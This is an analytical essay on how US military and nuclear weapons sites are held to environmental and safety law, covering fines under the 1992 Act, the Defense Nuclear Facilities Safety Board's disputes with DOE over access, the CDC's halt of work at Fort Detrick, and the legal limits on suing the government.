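EPA only began this measurement in 1993, after the Act had passed, so it doesn't show whether waste compliance was already improving. In 1986 GAO found that agencies took a long time to correct known hazardous waste problems, and that regulators had rarely gone beyond warning letters. But GAO also noticed that agencies had started to take RCRA more seriously during 1985, so compliance may already have been improving before the Act.

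More inspection may also have contributed to the rise in compliance. Along with the fines, the 1992 Act required EPA to inspect federal hazardous waste sites at the sites' expense. The compliance rate could even have risen without any change in conduct if inspectors began visiting more small and simple sites, because the share with serious violations would then have fallen anyway.

Plant closures are a less convincing explanation. DOE was shutting weapons plants around 1990, largely because of their safety and environmental problems. A closed plant produces less new waste, but it still has to store the old waste lawfully. More importantly, it also discharges less dirty water, so closures should have improved both rates, but the water rate collapsed.

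The Supreme Court's ruling may have contributed to that collapse, because before 1992 some lower courts had allowed states to seek punitive fines under the water law. But a single ruling seems unlikely to have caused such a long decline. The trade publication *Inside EPA*, which Siegel cites, suggested that regulators had also cut back on inspections. Siegel adds that managers of federal sites struggle to get money for environmental work that no regulator is forcing them to do. If so, part of the improvement in waste compliance after 1992 may have come from money that managers moved out of water work. Stricter permits or a change in how EPA counted violations could also have lowered the water figures. In that case, compliance at private plants should have dropped over the same years.

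The other laws fit this pattern less well. Compliance with the air law stayed between 84 and 90 percent, although courts disagreed about whether states could fine federal sites under it. Compliance with the drinking water law stayed above 90 percent throughout, although Congress did not allow punitive fines under that law until several years after it allowed them under the waste law. If immunity alone caused federal sites to neglect a law, these rates should have fallen too.

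Military sites may also have done better than the federal average on water. Bruce DeGrazia of the Department of Defense (DoD) testified that 98 percent of DoD's nearly 1,900 water permits were in compliance in 1998, at a 1999 hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works printed as *Clean Water Act Issues* (2000). EPA's figure for all federal sites that year was 61.5 percent. The two figures probably measure different things. DoD's written testimony counted 37 enforcement actions in 1998, about 2 percent of its permit total, so DoD may have counted every permit without an enforcement action as compliant.

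That would be a generous test, because regulators often did not act. GAO's *Water Pollution* (1988) examined the 150 federal sites with major discharge permits in fiscal 1986 and 1987. In an average quarter, a fifth were in significant noncompliance. Regulators were due to take enforcement action in 46 cases, but GAO could confirm that they acted on time in only eight. They were late in 31 others, and those sites went a year on average without any action. The Navy and DOE had the highest rates of noncompliance.

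The same audit has the best evidence on why enforcement might work. Officials blamed the delays on slow federal budgeting and procurement. GAO checked the corrections that sites had made in two EPA regions and found that about three-quarters needed only ordinary operating money or staff time. It concluded that the sites gave compliance a low priority. Both the regulators and the agencies agreed that enforcement actions had raised that priority and produced prompt repairs. Those actions were mostly orders and agreements without punitive fines, so they are better evidence for enforcement in general than for fines.

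The 1992 Act probably helped. The waste rate rose quickly after Congress exposed federal sites to fines, and the obvious alternative explanations account for only part of the gap between the waste and water rates. But the figures can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the inspections, and 1993 is a poor starting point.

### Public and private facilities

Even where regulators can fine public bodies, they seem to comply less well than private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work, since a municipal incinerator and a corporate aluminium smelter differ too much. They studied compliance with the Clean Air Act at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and with the Safe Drinking Water Act at 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments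 owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities.

They then used regression to estimate how much ownership mattered, controlling for the facility's size or type, its past violations, earlier action by regulators, local poverty and unemployment, the state and the year.

| Outcome in a year | Average for all facilities | Estimated difference if public |
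|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the air law | About 11% of facilities | About 9% higher |
| High-priority violation of the air law | About 5% of facilities | About 20% higher |
| Drinking water health violations | 0.15 per utility | 14% higher |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 0.69 per utility | 29% higher |

The percentages are relative to the average, and the absolute gaps are small, at about one facility in a hundred for high-priority air violations. The monitoring result is probably the most informative, because a utility can exceed a health limit when its river is dirty, but whether it takes and reports samples depends on how its managers run it.

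Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air law were also about 20 percent less likely than private ones to be fined. Public water utilities were slightly less likely than private ones to face formal enforcement, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both findings to incentives. A private firm can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. A public agency that breaks the law also mostly avoids the loss of customers and investors that a firm may face. Penalising an agency is riskier because regulators know its political allies can get the penalty overturned. Regulators also cannot credibly threaten to close an essential service; in their example, the EPA could hardly shut down the US Navy.

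The study did not report results for military sites separately. Its water data covered every utility above the size limit, so they may include some large bases with their own supply. But local governments owned most of the public facilities, and federal bodies of all kinds owned only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities. In a wider air comparison that covered every kind of large facility, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The Navy example suggests that the theory should apply at least as strongly to the armed forces, which have powerful allies and no competitors, but this is still a prediction. The study also did not cover hazardous waste law, where federal sites improved so much.

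### Moving public money around

The usual objection to these fines is that they move money from one public account to another. Taxpayers pay either way, and the agency has less left for the repair. Konisky and Teodoro accept part of this objection, noting that a fine on an agency penalises the same public that the regulator serves.

A fine that moves public money between agencies can still influence the manager who decides whether to fix a leak, because that manager has a budget and would rather keep it. Suppose a site saves *s* dollars by putting off a repair for a year, and a regulator has a probability *p* of catching it and imposing a fine of *f*. Delay saves money, on average, unless *p* × *f* is greater than *s*. If the site is immune from punitive fines, *f* is zero until a court issues an order, so delay always saves money until then. Once the site can be fined, delay carries a financial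 risk. If putting off the repair for a year saves $1 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the fine has to exceed $5 million to make the repair worthwhile.

Actual fines were much smaller. *Federal Facilities Compliance Act (FFCA)* (Houghton, 1996) reproduces DoD's answers to questions from Senator John McCain. In the first three fiscal years after the Act, regulators assessed $13.8 million in waste fines against DoD, nearly four-fifths of it against the Army. By March 1996, DoD reported having paid $2.7 million after negotiation and carried out $1.6 million in environmental projects in place of fines. For comparison, DoD planned to spend $215 million on its sewage and wastewater plants in fiscal 2000 alone.

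So fines can't have forced DoD into expensive work it didn't want to do. But they could have prompted cheap fixes, which were all that most of the violations seemed to need. The most common violations were bad labels, waste kept on site for more than 90 days, failure to check whether waste was hazardous, and missing training. A modest fine, and the embarrassment of explaining it to a superior, might be enough to get someone to correct problems like these. Fines sometimes came before Congress too. The defence act for fiscal 2001 authorised payment of numerous environmental fines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Cleanup and Environmental Programs*.

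The environmental projects also weaken the objection. In fiscal 1995 they were worth about as much as the fines DoD paid in cash. The Army used them to replace a hazardous solvent with a safer one and to train its compliance officers, so the money stayed with the polluter but was spent on reducing pollution. Congress had also restricted how states could spend the cash, as a heading in EPA's *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* on the 1992 Act indicates, and states generally have to spend it on environmental work.

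A fine's effect therefore depends on who pays it. A commander has a reason to avoid another fine if the money comes from the base's own budget, but if someone else covers it, the fine mostly moves money between government accounts.

### Gaps in the water and air laws

A state can now fine an Army base for mislabelling a drum of solvent. Under the Clean Water Act, however, the state cannot fine the base for discharging that solvent into a river in breach of its water permit unless the base then disobeys a court order.

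The 1999 bill would have closed that gap, and DoD supported most of it. DeGrazia told the Senate committee that DoD should face the same water penalties as a private person wherever possible. His main objection was that the bill would also remove the president's power to exempt federal sites from the Clean Water Act. DoD argued in written testimony that presidents had rarely used the power and had not abused it. The bill failed, and in 2026 President Trump used the power for the Air Force's training flights over Oregon and neighbouring states.

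DoD was less accommodating about CERCLA, the cleanup law. DeGrazia argued that waiting for a state's permission before starting a new discharge does no harm, but that pollution already in the ground may spread while agencies go to court. Forty-one state attorneys general had signed a letter disputing that a clearer waiver would cause delay. The committee's chairman, John Chafee, told DeGrazia he had "a pretty strong hand", observing that DoD had the final say over a cleanup, so states could only negotiate.

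By 2008, EPA's *Basic Information* on federal sites listed laws that gave the agency explicit authority to fine those sites. The list included the air, waste and drinking water laws but not the Clean Water Act.

The air law is in between. EPA claims the power to fine federal sites under it, but whether a state can impose a punitive fine depends on where the site is, because federal appeals courts have split. In *How Clearly Does Congress Need to Waive Sovereign Immunity?*, Allen (2022) explains that some judges found a waiver in the air law's purpose and history, while others followed the 1992 ruling and demanded explicit words. Allen reviewed the opinions of eight sitting justices and predicted that six would find no waiver. If that is right, a state that takes the question to the Supreme Court will probably lose, and Congress will have to amend the air law again to allow these fines.

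## Independent oversight bodies and the limits of advice

A state can now fine a weapons plant for mishandling chemical waste, but no outside body can fine the Department of Energy (DOE), or halt its work, over poor fire protection in a plutonium building. DOE regulates nuclear safety inside the plants itself, with advice from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 instead of a regulator. No energy secretary rejected the board's advice in its first decade. Since then, DOE has rejected some of the advice, failed to finish carrying out some of it, and twice tried to restrict what the board can see.

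### How the board works

The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. By law they must be recognised authorities on nuclear safety, and at most three can come from the same party. The board needs three members for a quorum. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has about 110 staff to oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors monitor daily operations at five of the sites: Hanford, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Savannah River, and Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The inspectors write weekly reports, and engineers assigned to the other five sites write monthly ones.

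Most of the board's advice never becomes a formal recommendation. In fiscal 2024 it sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports attached, and required DOE to reply to ten of them. One of its concerns was a plutonium plant planned for Savannah River, whose designers had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for an explanation.

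For more serious problems, the board can publish a recommendation, which the energy secretary must answer in writing. The secretary must either accept it and produce a plan for carrying it out, or reject it and give reasons. If the board repeats a rejected recommendation, the secretary makes the final decision and reports it to Congress.

The law also requires DOE to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites, people and information the board considers necessary. But the board cannot fine DOE or order it to do anything, so its usual remedy when DOE refuses a request is to list the refusal in its twice-yearly report to Congress.

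### One accepted recommendation and one rejected

In Recommendation 2020-1, the board found that DOE's nuclear safety rules were too vague for its sites to apply consistently. DOE agreed to a plan whose main item was a new order on the "safety basis", the documents that analyse what could go wrong at a nuclear facility and set the controls. Experts from industry, DOE and the board helped draft the order, which DOE was due to issue by 27 December 2024.

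DOE did not issue the order. In May 2025 it told the board that it could not give a date for the order or for two related standards until it understood the effects of changes within the department. Lee (2026), the board's only remaining member, reported this to Congress in January. By July 2026 DOE had completed none of the outstanding work on the board's open recommendations. More than five years after DOE accepted the board's advice, the main result was a draft.

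DOE rejected Recommendation 2019-2 outright. The recommendation concerned the plant at Savannah River that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The board thought a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give large doses of radiation to people working elsewhere on the site. It wanted DOE to take precautions immediately and install better safety systems over the longer term. DOE replied that the improvements it was already making were enough. The board repeated the recommendation, and DOE rejected it again.

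The board then fell back on its power to demand reports, and in October 2023 it required DOE to report every year on its progress in upgrading the tritium plant's safety systems. This was a reasonable substitute because DOE had said it was making improvements and the board could now check. But DOE missed the report due in April 2026 and gave no explanation.

### Safety gains, infighting and the 2018 order

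DOE did act on some of the board's other recommendations, and some of that work removed obvious hazards. In 1994 the board urged DOE to deal with plutonium that had been sitting in tanks and unsuitable containers since the weapons plants stopped production, and DOE spent years converting and repackaging it. In 2012 the board recommended cleaning up a contaminated building at Savannah River, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of campaign groups, credits the board with saving millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by giving DOE grounds to change or cancel buildings. That figure is hard to check because nobody can count accidents that didn't happen.

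By 2018 the board was in trouble internally. Its chairman, Sean Sullivan, had proposed to the White House in 2017 that the board be abolished. Two outside assessments in 2018, from the National Academy of Public Administration and the inspector general who covers the board, traced its problems mainly to divisions among its members. The board and its staff had lost confidence in each other, and morale was very low. The board has since largely recovered, and GAO found in 2025 that it had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from outside reviewers.

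In May 2018, while the board was at its weakest, DOE issued an order limiting the board's access. ProPublica reported that the order kept sensitive information from the board and required DOE officials to speak to it "with one voice". It also cut the list of buildings the board could oversee, potentially by 71 percent, by dropping facilities where an accident would not endanger the public outside the fence. The board's staff thought this would exclude the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository in New Mexico. An NNSA official said the board would keep some access to the excluded buildings. Workers would still have had less protection, and worker safety was an explicit subject of half of the board's 41 technical reports up to then.

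The board held a public hearing and questioned DOE officials about the order, according to Defense Daily. Congress then settled most of the argument in the defence act for fiscal 2020, which limited the secretary's grounds for refusing access and made clear that the board could see drafts and other "deliberative" material. In 2020 GAO concluded that DOE was wrong to claim it could decide what access the board needed. DOE replaced the order and, at Congress's direction, signed an agreement with the board in February 2022. *Deal Makes Clear DOE to 'Fully Cooperate' With DNFSB Fact Finding* (Barber, 2022) reports that under the agreement DOE would refuse access only in limited cases, such as when somebody lacked a security clearance. DOE refused none of the board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor.

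The repair took nearly four years and required an act of Congress. But the act also stopped most board members from staying on after their terms expired, so the board would shrink whenever a president was slow to replace them.

### How the board lost its quorum

Joyce Connery, chair of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), retired in January 2025, and the board has had no quorum since 31 January, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. Two members remained until Thomas Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the board had sent the White House a list of possible nominees. President Trump had still not nominated anyone by November 2026.

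The board was not short of money. The White House requested $45 million for the board for fiscal 2027, up from the $42 million that Congress had provided the year before. ExchangeMonitor reported that the board had 106 staff in October 2025, was hiring, and had avoided compulsory layoffs, and that its inspectors had produced 249 weekly reports in the fiscal year that had just ended. The inspectors were among the staff the board could keep at work during that autumn's government shutdown. This was useful because, as DNFSB's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026) describes, some NNSA contractors continued significant work while few federal staff were there to watch.

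Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from DOE. Some DOE officials have since argued that they need not answer because there is no quorum. Lee disputes this, and the access provision does not make DOE's duty to cooperate depend on how many seats are filled. Still, the White House could weaken the board's advice by making no nominations, without cutting the budget or asking Congress for anything.

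In October 2025, just before Summers left, the board reported that DOE was prioritizing new production capacity over safety work in the plutonium building at Los Alamos. It also reported that DOE had delayed improvements to fire protection and to glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. A glove box caught fire the following June. According to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026), the board told Congress that this was the fourth preventable fire of its kind since 2023, and most of the building's glove boxes lacked the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. A full board could have responded with a recommendation that the secretary had to answer, but Lee could only write letters.

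### DOE's case for refusing access

DOE delayed the board's requests before it began to refuse them. NNSA is building an underground laboratory in Nevada for subcritical experiments, which use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. NNSA's own experts had found no technical justification for exempting the laboratory from fire safety rules. The board's staff tried for five months in 2025 to discuss the matter. While they waited, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption, so the board could only object after the decision.

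On 10 March 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office, sent instructions to the managers of DOE's sites. The full text appears in a letter that Lee (2026) wrote to the energy secretary in April. They told staff not to answer any request that might fall outside the board's authority until headquarters had reviewed it, and gave several reasons:

- The board is an adviser and cannot direct operations.
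- It may review only the safety standards now in force, so it should not receive drafts or records of internal deliberation, which the president and secretary are entitled to protect.
- Its authority covers "defense nuclear facilities", and many buildings on DOE's sites are something else.
- Congress excluded the safety of atomic weapons from its functions.

DOE is right that the board cannot give orders, and Lee agrees that it does not oversee the design of weapons. The board's staff may also sometimes ask for too much, as some site managers had complained. But DOE's legal argument on access is weak. The law gives the board access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", and allows the secretary to refuse only people who lack a clearance or a need for the information. It also forbids the board to publish deliberative material, which would be pointless if the board were not supposed to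 receive any. The two officials cited the weapons exclusion but left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work.

Lee's lawyers raised these points with DOE's lawyers on 18 March and had received no reply by the end of April. DOE also missed the board's 30 May deadline for a formal answer. In her July report to Congress, Lee (2026) listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly refused between January and June. DOE refused some of these before the March instructions, but cited the instructions in refusing several others.

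| What DOE refused | The reason it gave |
|---|---|
| NNSA's regular call with its sites about safety and operations | Only for NNSA's staff and contractors |
| Uncensored reports from managers in Nevada, and notices of start-ups | Parts concerned facilities outside the board's authority |
| The uncensored schedule of safety-basis work in Nevada | The same |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant | "deliberative or pre-decisional" |
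| Meetings to plan upgrades to buildings and equipment | Pre-decisional, and largely about facilities outside the board's authority |
| Reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex | "intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| Meetings about subcritical experiments | An "internal review" |
| The schedule of those experiments | Went beyond the board's "specific mission and operational focus" |

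DOE did not give classification as a reason for any of these refusals. It mostly claimed a right to keep its own discussions private. Secrecy is the strongest argument for keeping outsiders away from weapons work, but the board's staff can hold clearances. Some of the refusals look minor, and DOE did supply the slides from the safety call. The refusal to share the Pantex reviews is harder to excuse, because the board needed them to judge whether DOE had good technical grounds for the exemptions.

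DOE had also left other requests unanswered for months, which Lee counted as refusals in effect. They included one for a draft of its rules on workers' exposure to radiation. The most worrying case involved equipment at Pantex that tests the electrical parts of nuclear explosives during assembly and dismantling. Stray electricity in a nuclear explosive is dangerous, so the board's staff had begun to check whether the equipment was safe. On 11 March, the day after the date on the instructions, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. Four months later it had still not decided.

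In July the board also announced that it was "not currently posting technical documents", including its inspectors' weekly reports, while it worked with DOE on how to review them for sensitive material, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Such a review may be justified, since details that are harmless on their own can together reveal something secret. But the reports had been a main source of information for neighbours and local journalists, who now had to wait for the board to agree on a review process with the agency it was reporting on.

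DOE did not immediately comment on the July report when ExchangeMonitor asked about it for *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. In August, DOE announced Project Velocity, under which it revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. DOE describes this as a move from checking procedures to holding contractors responsible for results. That might work for common accidents, whose results show up quickly, but it is riskier for rare ones, such as the reactor accident that experts feared at Savannah River in the 1980s.

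Opposition has grown since then. A bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature voted unanimously in September to send letters warning of an "urgent threat" to workers and communities, according to *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (nuclear-news, 2026). On 20 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking DOE's inspector general to find out who had influenced Project Velocity and whether DOE had assessed the risks.

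Some of the board's findings were still reaching the public. In October, ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) drew on a September report by the board's staff about the New Mexico repository. But DOE was still refusing access on 12 November, when the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) brought critics together. On 23 November, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that the board could not see everything it wanted to in Nevada.

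### The regulator that stopped work at an Army laboratory

The US military does answer to a civilian regulator with real power when it handles dangerous germs. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run, regulates several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. Congress greatly strengthened the controls in 2002, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores. The FBI later blamed a scientist at an Army laboratory.

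A laboratory must register before it may hold any of these agents. The FBI screens everyone with access to them, and inspectors check the laboratory's safety and security. The programme can suspend or cancel a registration, and serious violations can lead to fines or prosecution. The law has no general exception for the armed forces, and it defines a "person" to include federal bodies. In Department of Energy v. Ohio (1992), the Supreme Court found that the penalty sections of the waste and water laws lacked such a definition.

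Even so, the programme missed a serious failure for more than a decade. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for testing detectors. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of the supposedly dead samples and told the CDC. Investigators found that Dugway had made 575 shipments containing live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world since 2004. Nobody fell ill, though some people took antibiotics as a precaution.

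Dugway's tests had been too weak to detect the surviving spores. A Pentagon review found that the military's laboratories used different methods for killing spores and for checking that they were dead, and had no accepted standard to follow. The civilian regulator shared the blame because it had no detailed rules for proving that a sample was dead until 2017. In September 2015, after inspectors found anthrax outside the sealed areas at Dugway, the Army secretary halted work on dangerous agents at every military laboratory that handled them.

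In July 2019 the CDC, acting for the programme, ordered the Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work on the listed agents, and suspended its registration. A flood in May 2018 had wrecked the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's waste water, and the Army had switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and found leaks and mechanical faults in the new system, and staff who did not consistently follow the new procedures. The Army said that nothing dangerous had escaped.

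The laboratory had to satisfy the CDC before it could restart. It resumed limited work in November 2019 and regained its full registration in late March 2020, about eight months after the order. During that time, the country's main military laboratory for Ebola and plague could do little or no research on either disease. The interruption harmed defence, and the prospect of similar harm made Congress unwilling to put a regulator over the weapons plants.

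### Where an overseer's power comes from

The Fort Detrick and Nevada cases are comparable because both concerned safety equipment at a government laboratory doing hazardous defence work. At Fort Detrick, the Army could not resume work until the CDC was satisfied. In Nevada, NNSA approved its own exemption from fire rules while the board was still asking for a meeting. The board's engineers may have been as capable as the CDC's inspectors, but NNSA faced no consequences for making them wait.

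Access also depends on whether refusing it carries a penalty. A laboratory that shut out the CDC's inspectors would risk its registration. DOE faces no penalty, so it can ignore a request from the board for months and keep operating. It has been able to refuse access even though the board's legal right to it is broad and, since 2020, unusually clear.

But the power to stop work did not help anyone discover the anthrax shipments. The programme's inspectors visited Dugway occasionally and checked it against rules that did not cover the problem. The board's resident inspectors are at their sites every week and can investigate anything that affects nuclear safety, so they are probably better placed to notice a hazard that the rules have missed. An ideal overseer would combine that regular presence and broad remit with the power to stop work.

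Publication matters most to an oversight body with few other powers. The board's recommendations work by embarrassing DOE or prompting questions from Congress, so the board loses much of its influence when its reports stop appearing. The pathogen programme publishes far less, partly because the law restricts what it can reveal about individual laboratories. The public did not learn of the Fort Detrick order until August 2019, and the CDC cited national security when it declined to explain its reasons. The order worked despite this secrecy, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the regulator is doing its job, and the long failure at Dugway suggests that it was not.

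The two bodies also differ in how easily a president can disable them. The board loses its most important powers when three of its five seats are empty, so a president can weaken it simply by not filling vacancies. The pathogen programme works through the staff of two large departments and needs no quorum to suspend a registration. The programme is less independent in other ways, because political appointees head both departments and both run laboratories that it regulates. But to weaken it, a president would have to act visibly, such as by cutting its staff or overruling a decision.

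A civilian regulator might be less firm with a warhead plant than the CDC was with Fort Detrick. The Army could put off most of its pathogen research for a few months without weakening the nuclear deterrent, whereas a long halt at Pantex or Los Alamos could delay warheads. A regulator might hesitate to order such a halt, and a president might overrule the regulator. But a regulator has options short of a complete shutdown. The CDC let the Army restart some of its work once it had fixed enough of the problems, and a nuclear regulator could stop one process or one row of glove boxes while the rest of the plant kept running.

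## Lawsuits and compensation

When no regulator will act against a military site, the people who live or work there can sue. They can ask a judge to order the agency running the site to obey the law from now on, or they can ask for money for harm it has already done. In 1976 Congress broadly waived the government's immunity from suits that seek an order, but suits for money still face exceptions that cover much of what a military does.

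Stanley Jaffee, a former soldier, alleged that the Army had ordered him to stand in an open field during a 1953 nuclear test in Nevada. He later developed cancer. He sued for damages and asked the court to make the government warn the other soldiers who had been there. A federal appeals court allowed the request for a warning to proceed in 1979, but rejected his claim for damages two years later.

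### Suits for an order

Suits to change future conduct have sometimes worked within a few years. The 1984 ruling on Y-12 brought DOE's weapons plants under hazardous waste law. In 1994 a New Mexico group, Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, sued DOE under the Clean Air Act over radioactive emissions from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A judge found in 1996 that 31 of the laboratory's 33 main stacks did not meet the rules, and DOE agreed to independent audits in a 1997 settlement.

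Campaigners sued over NNSA's plan to make plutonium cores for warheads at both Los Alamos and Savannah River. In September 2024, a judge ruled that NNSA had not properly studied the plan's effects across the whole weapons complex. In a January 2025 settlement, NNSA agreed to study those effects and to hold off on parts of the Savannah River project until the study was finished.

Judges are much less willing to stop military work altogether. The Supreme Court's 2008 sonar ruling is one example. The Court had ruled similarly in 1982, when the Navy was dropping bombs into the sea off the Puerto Rican island of Vieques without a water pollution permit. It held that a judge could order the Navy to apply for a permit and let the bombing continue in the meantime. These suits therefore work best for getting an agency to inspect, study or apply for something, and they don't compensate people who are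 already ill.

### Claims by service members

People seeking compensation mostly have to use the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets them sue over the negligence of federal employees roughly as if the government were a private employer. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. Congress wrote several exceptions into the Act, and the Supreme Court soon added another.

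In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court decided three cases together. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, and the other two cases concerned treatment by Army surgeons, one of whom had left a towel inside a patient. The Court held unanimously that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover injuries to service members that arise from activity "incident to service". It reasoned that no private employer has a comparable relationship with its workers, and that Congress had already provided veterans' benefits. Later courts added that lawsuits would undermine discipline. The rule also bars soldiers from suing over mistakes by civilian employees, according to Louisiana State University's legal teaching materials.

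The main dispute about *Feres* is whether Congress intended this. Figley (2019), a law teacher who defended the decision before a House subcommittee, called it a "good faith determination" of what Congress wanted. Critics, including Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, point out that Congress wrote a narrower military exception into the Act, for combatant activities in wartime, and could easily have excluded everything that happens to a soldier on duty if it had meant to. The critics' reading of the text seems stronger, but the Court has repeatedly declined to overrule the decision.

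The bar covers even deliberate harm. In 1958 the Army secretly gave doses of LSD to James Stanley, a sergeant who had volunteered to test protective clothing. He found out in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study. The Supreme Court rejected his suit by five votes to four in 1987. Congress eventually passed a law just for him, and he received about $400,000 in 1996.

In 2019 Congress allowed service members to file claims for medical malpractice, but only with DoD, which decides them. For most other hazards, *Feres* still prevents the people who work closest to military equipment from suing over it.

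### Policy choices and the downwinders

Civilians face a different obstacle, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", meaning a decision that the law left to an official's judgment. The exception is meant to stop judges from using negligence suits to second-guess government policy. *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act* (Cass, 1987), a study for a federal advisory body, called it "a continuing source of difficulty", because almost any decision involves some judgment.

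The leading military case came from people who lived downwind of open-air nuclear tests in Nevada. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Allen v. United States* (1987), nearly 1,200 people sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on fallout. Judge Bruce Jenkins in Utah tried 24 of the claims as samples, hoping to find a framework for the rest. In 1984 he ruled for the government on 14 and against it on nine, leaving one undecided. He found that officials had been negligent in how they monitored fallout and warned the people living under it.

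The appeals court reversed the government's nine losses without deciding whether the officials had been careless. It held that the Atomic Energy Commission's decisions about safety plans and public warnings were policy choices, since the Commission had to weigh public safety against the needs of the testing programme. LSU's *Atomic Fallout Cases* summarises the ruling as finding the government immune because it had acted intentionally. Judge Monroe McKay agreed that precedent required this result, but complained that American independence had not ended the rule that the king can do no wrong. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

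Courts have applied the exception well beyond bomb tests. Environmental Law Reporter's *Begay v. United States* (1985) describes how it defeated a suit by uranium miners who claimed that federal agencies had set no safety standards for the mines and had not warned them of known dangers. Environmental Law Reporter's *Aragon v. United States* (1998) describes how it also defeated a suit by well owners near an air base at Roswell, New Mexico, who blamed the base's waste water for solvent in their wells.

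A claimant can get past the exception by showing that an official broke a specific, binding instruction, because officials have no discretion to disobey one. This gives an agency that writes its own rules a reason to keep them vague. An agency that fails to warn residents about fallout may be liable for damages if its order requires a warning above a certain level, but it is probably protected if the order only requires a warning where practicable. External regulators could help even if they never fined anyone, because each precise rule they imposed would remove some of the agency's protection in court.

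### Waste burning at Groom Lake

In the 1990s, former workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada (Area 51), tried to use hazardous waste law to find out what they had breathed. According to The Spokesman-Review, they described working in thick smoke while the site burned waste in huge open trenches. Two widows and several workers brought citizen suits under RCRA, one against the Air Force and one against EPA, which was supposed to inspect the site. They asked for orders and civil penalties, so neither *Feres* nor the policy exception barred the suits.

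The Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The leading case on the privilege is a warning about how agencies use it. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, without any judge reading the report. When the families obtained it in 2000, they found much about poor maintenance but little about the secret equipment the Air Force had said it was protecting. A court still refused to reopen the case.

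In the Groom Lake case, Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the state secrets privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force would not confirm that the site had any hazardous waste. It relied on the "mosaic" theory, under which details that look harmless alone can reveal a secret when an enemy puts them together. Smoke from burning coatings, for example, might help a chemist work out what an aircraft is made of.

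The workers replied that Congress had already decided how to handle secrecy under RCRA, by letting the president exempt a site. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that this power had not replaced the state secrets privilege. Unlike the judges in the 1953 case, the Ninth Circuit judges read the classified statements. They concluded that the subject of the suit against the Air Force was itself a state secret, so the suit could not proceed. Judge Wallace Tashima thought the secrecy was justified but would have required an order from the president, as the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential* reported. The Supreme Court refused to hear the workers' appeal, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

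The suit against EPA changed more, although the workers lost most of it too. EPA inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, after the workers sued, so the appeals court dismissed their demand for an inspection. The Air Force gave EPA an inventory of its waste, and the two agencies agreed in writing on future compliance. Nevada officials with security clearances could read the inspection report.

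RCRA also requires EPA to publish such reports, with no exception for classified ones. The trial judge gave EPA time to seek an exemption, and on 29 September 1995 President Bill Clinton exempted the site from any waste rule that would require it to disclose classified information to unauthorised people. Later presidents have kept renewing the exemption, but the rules on storing and burning waste still apply.

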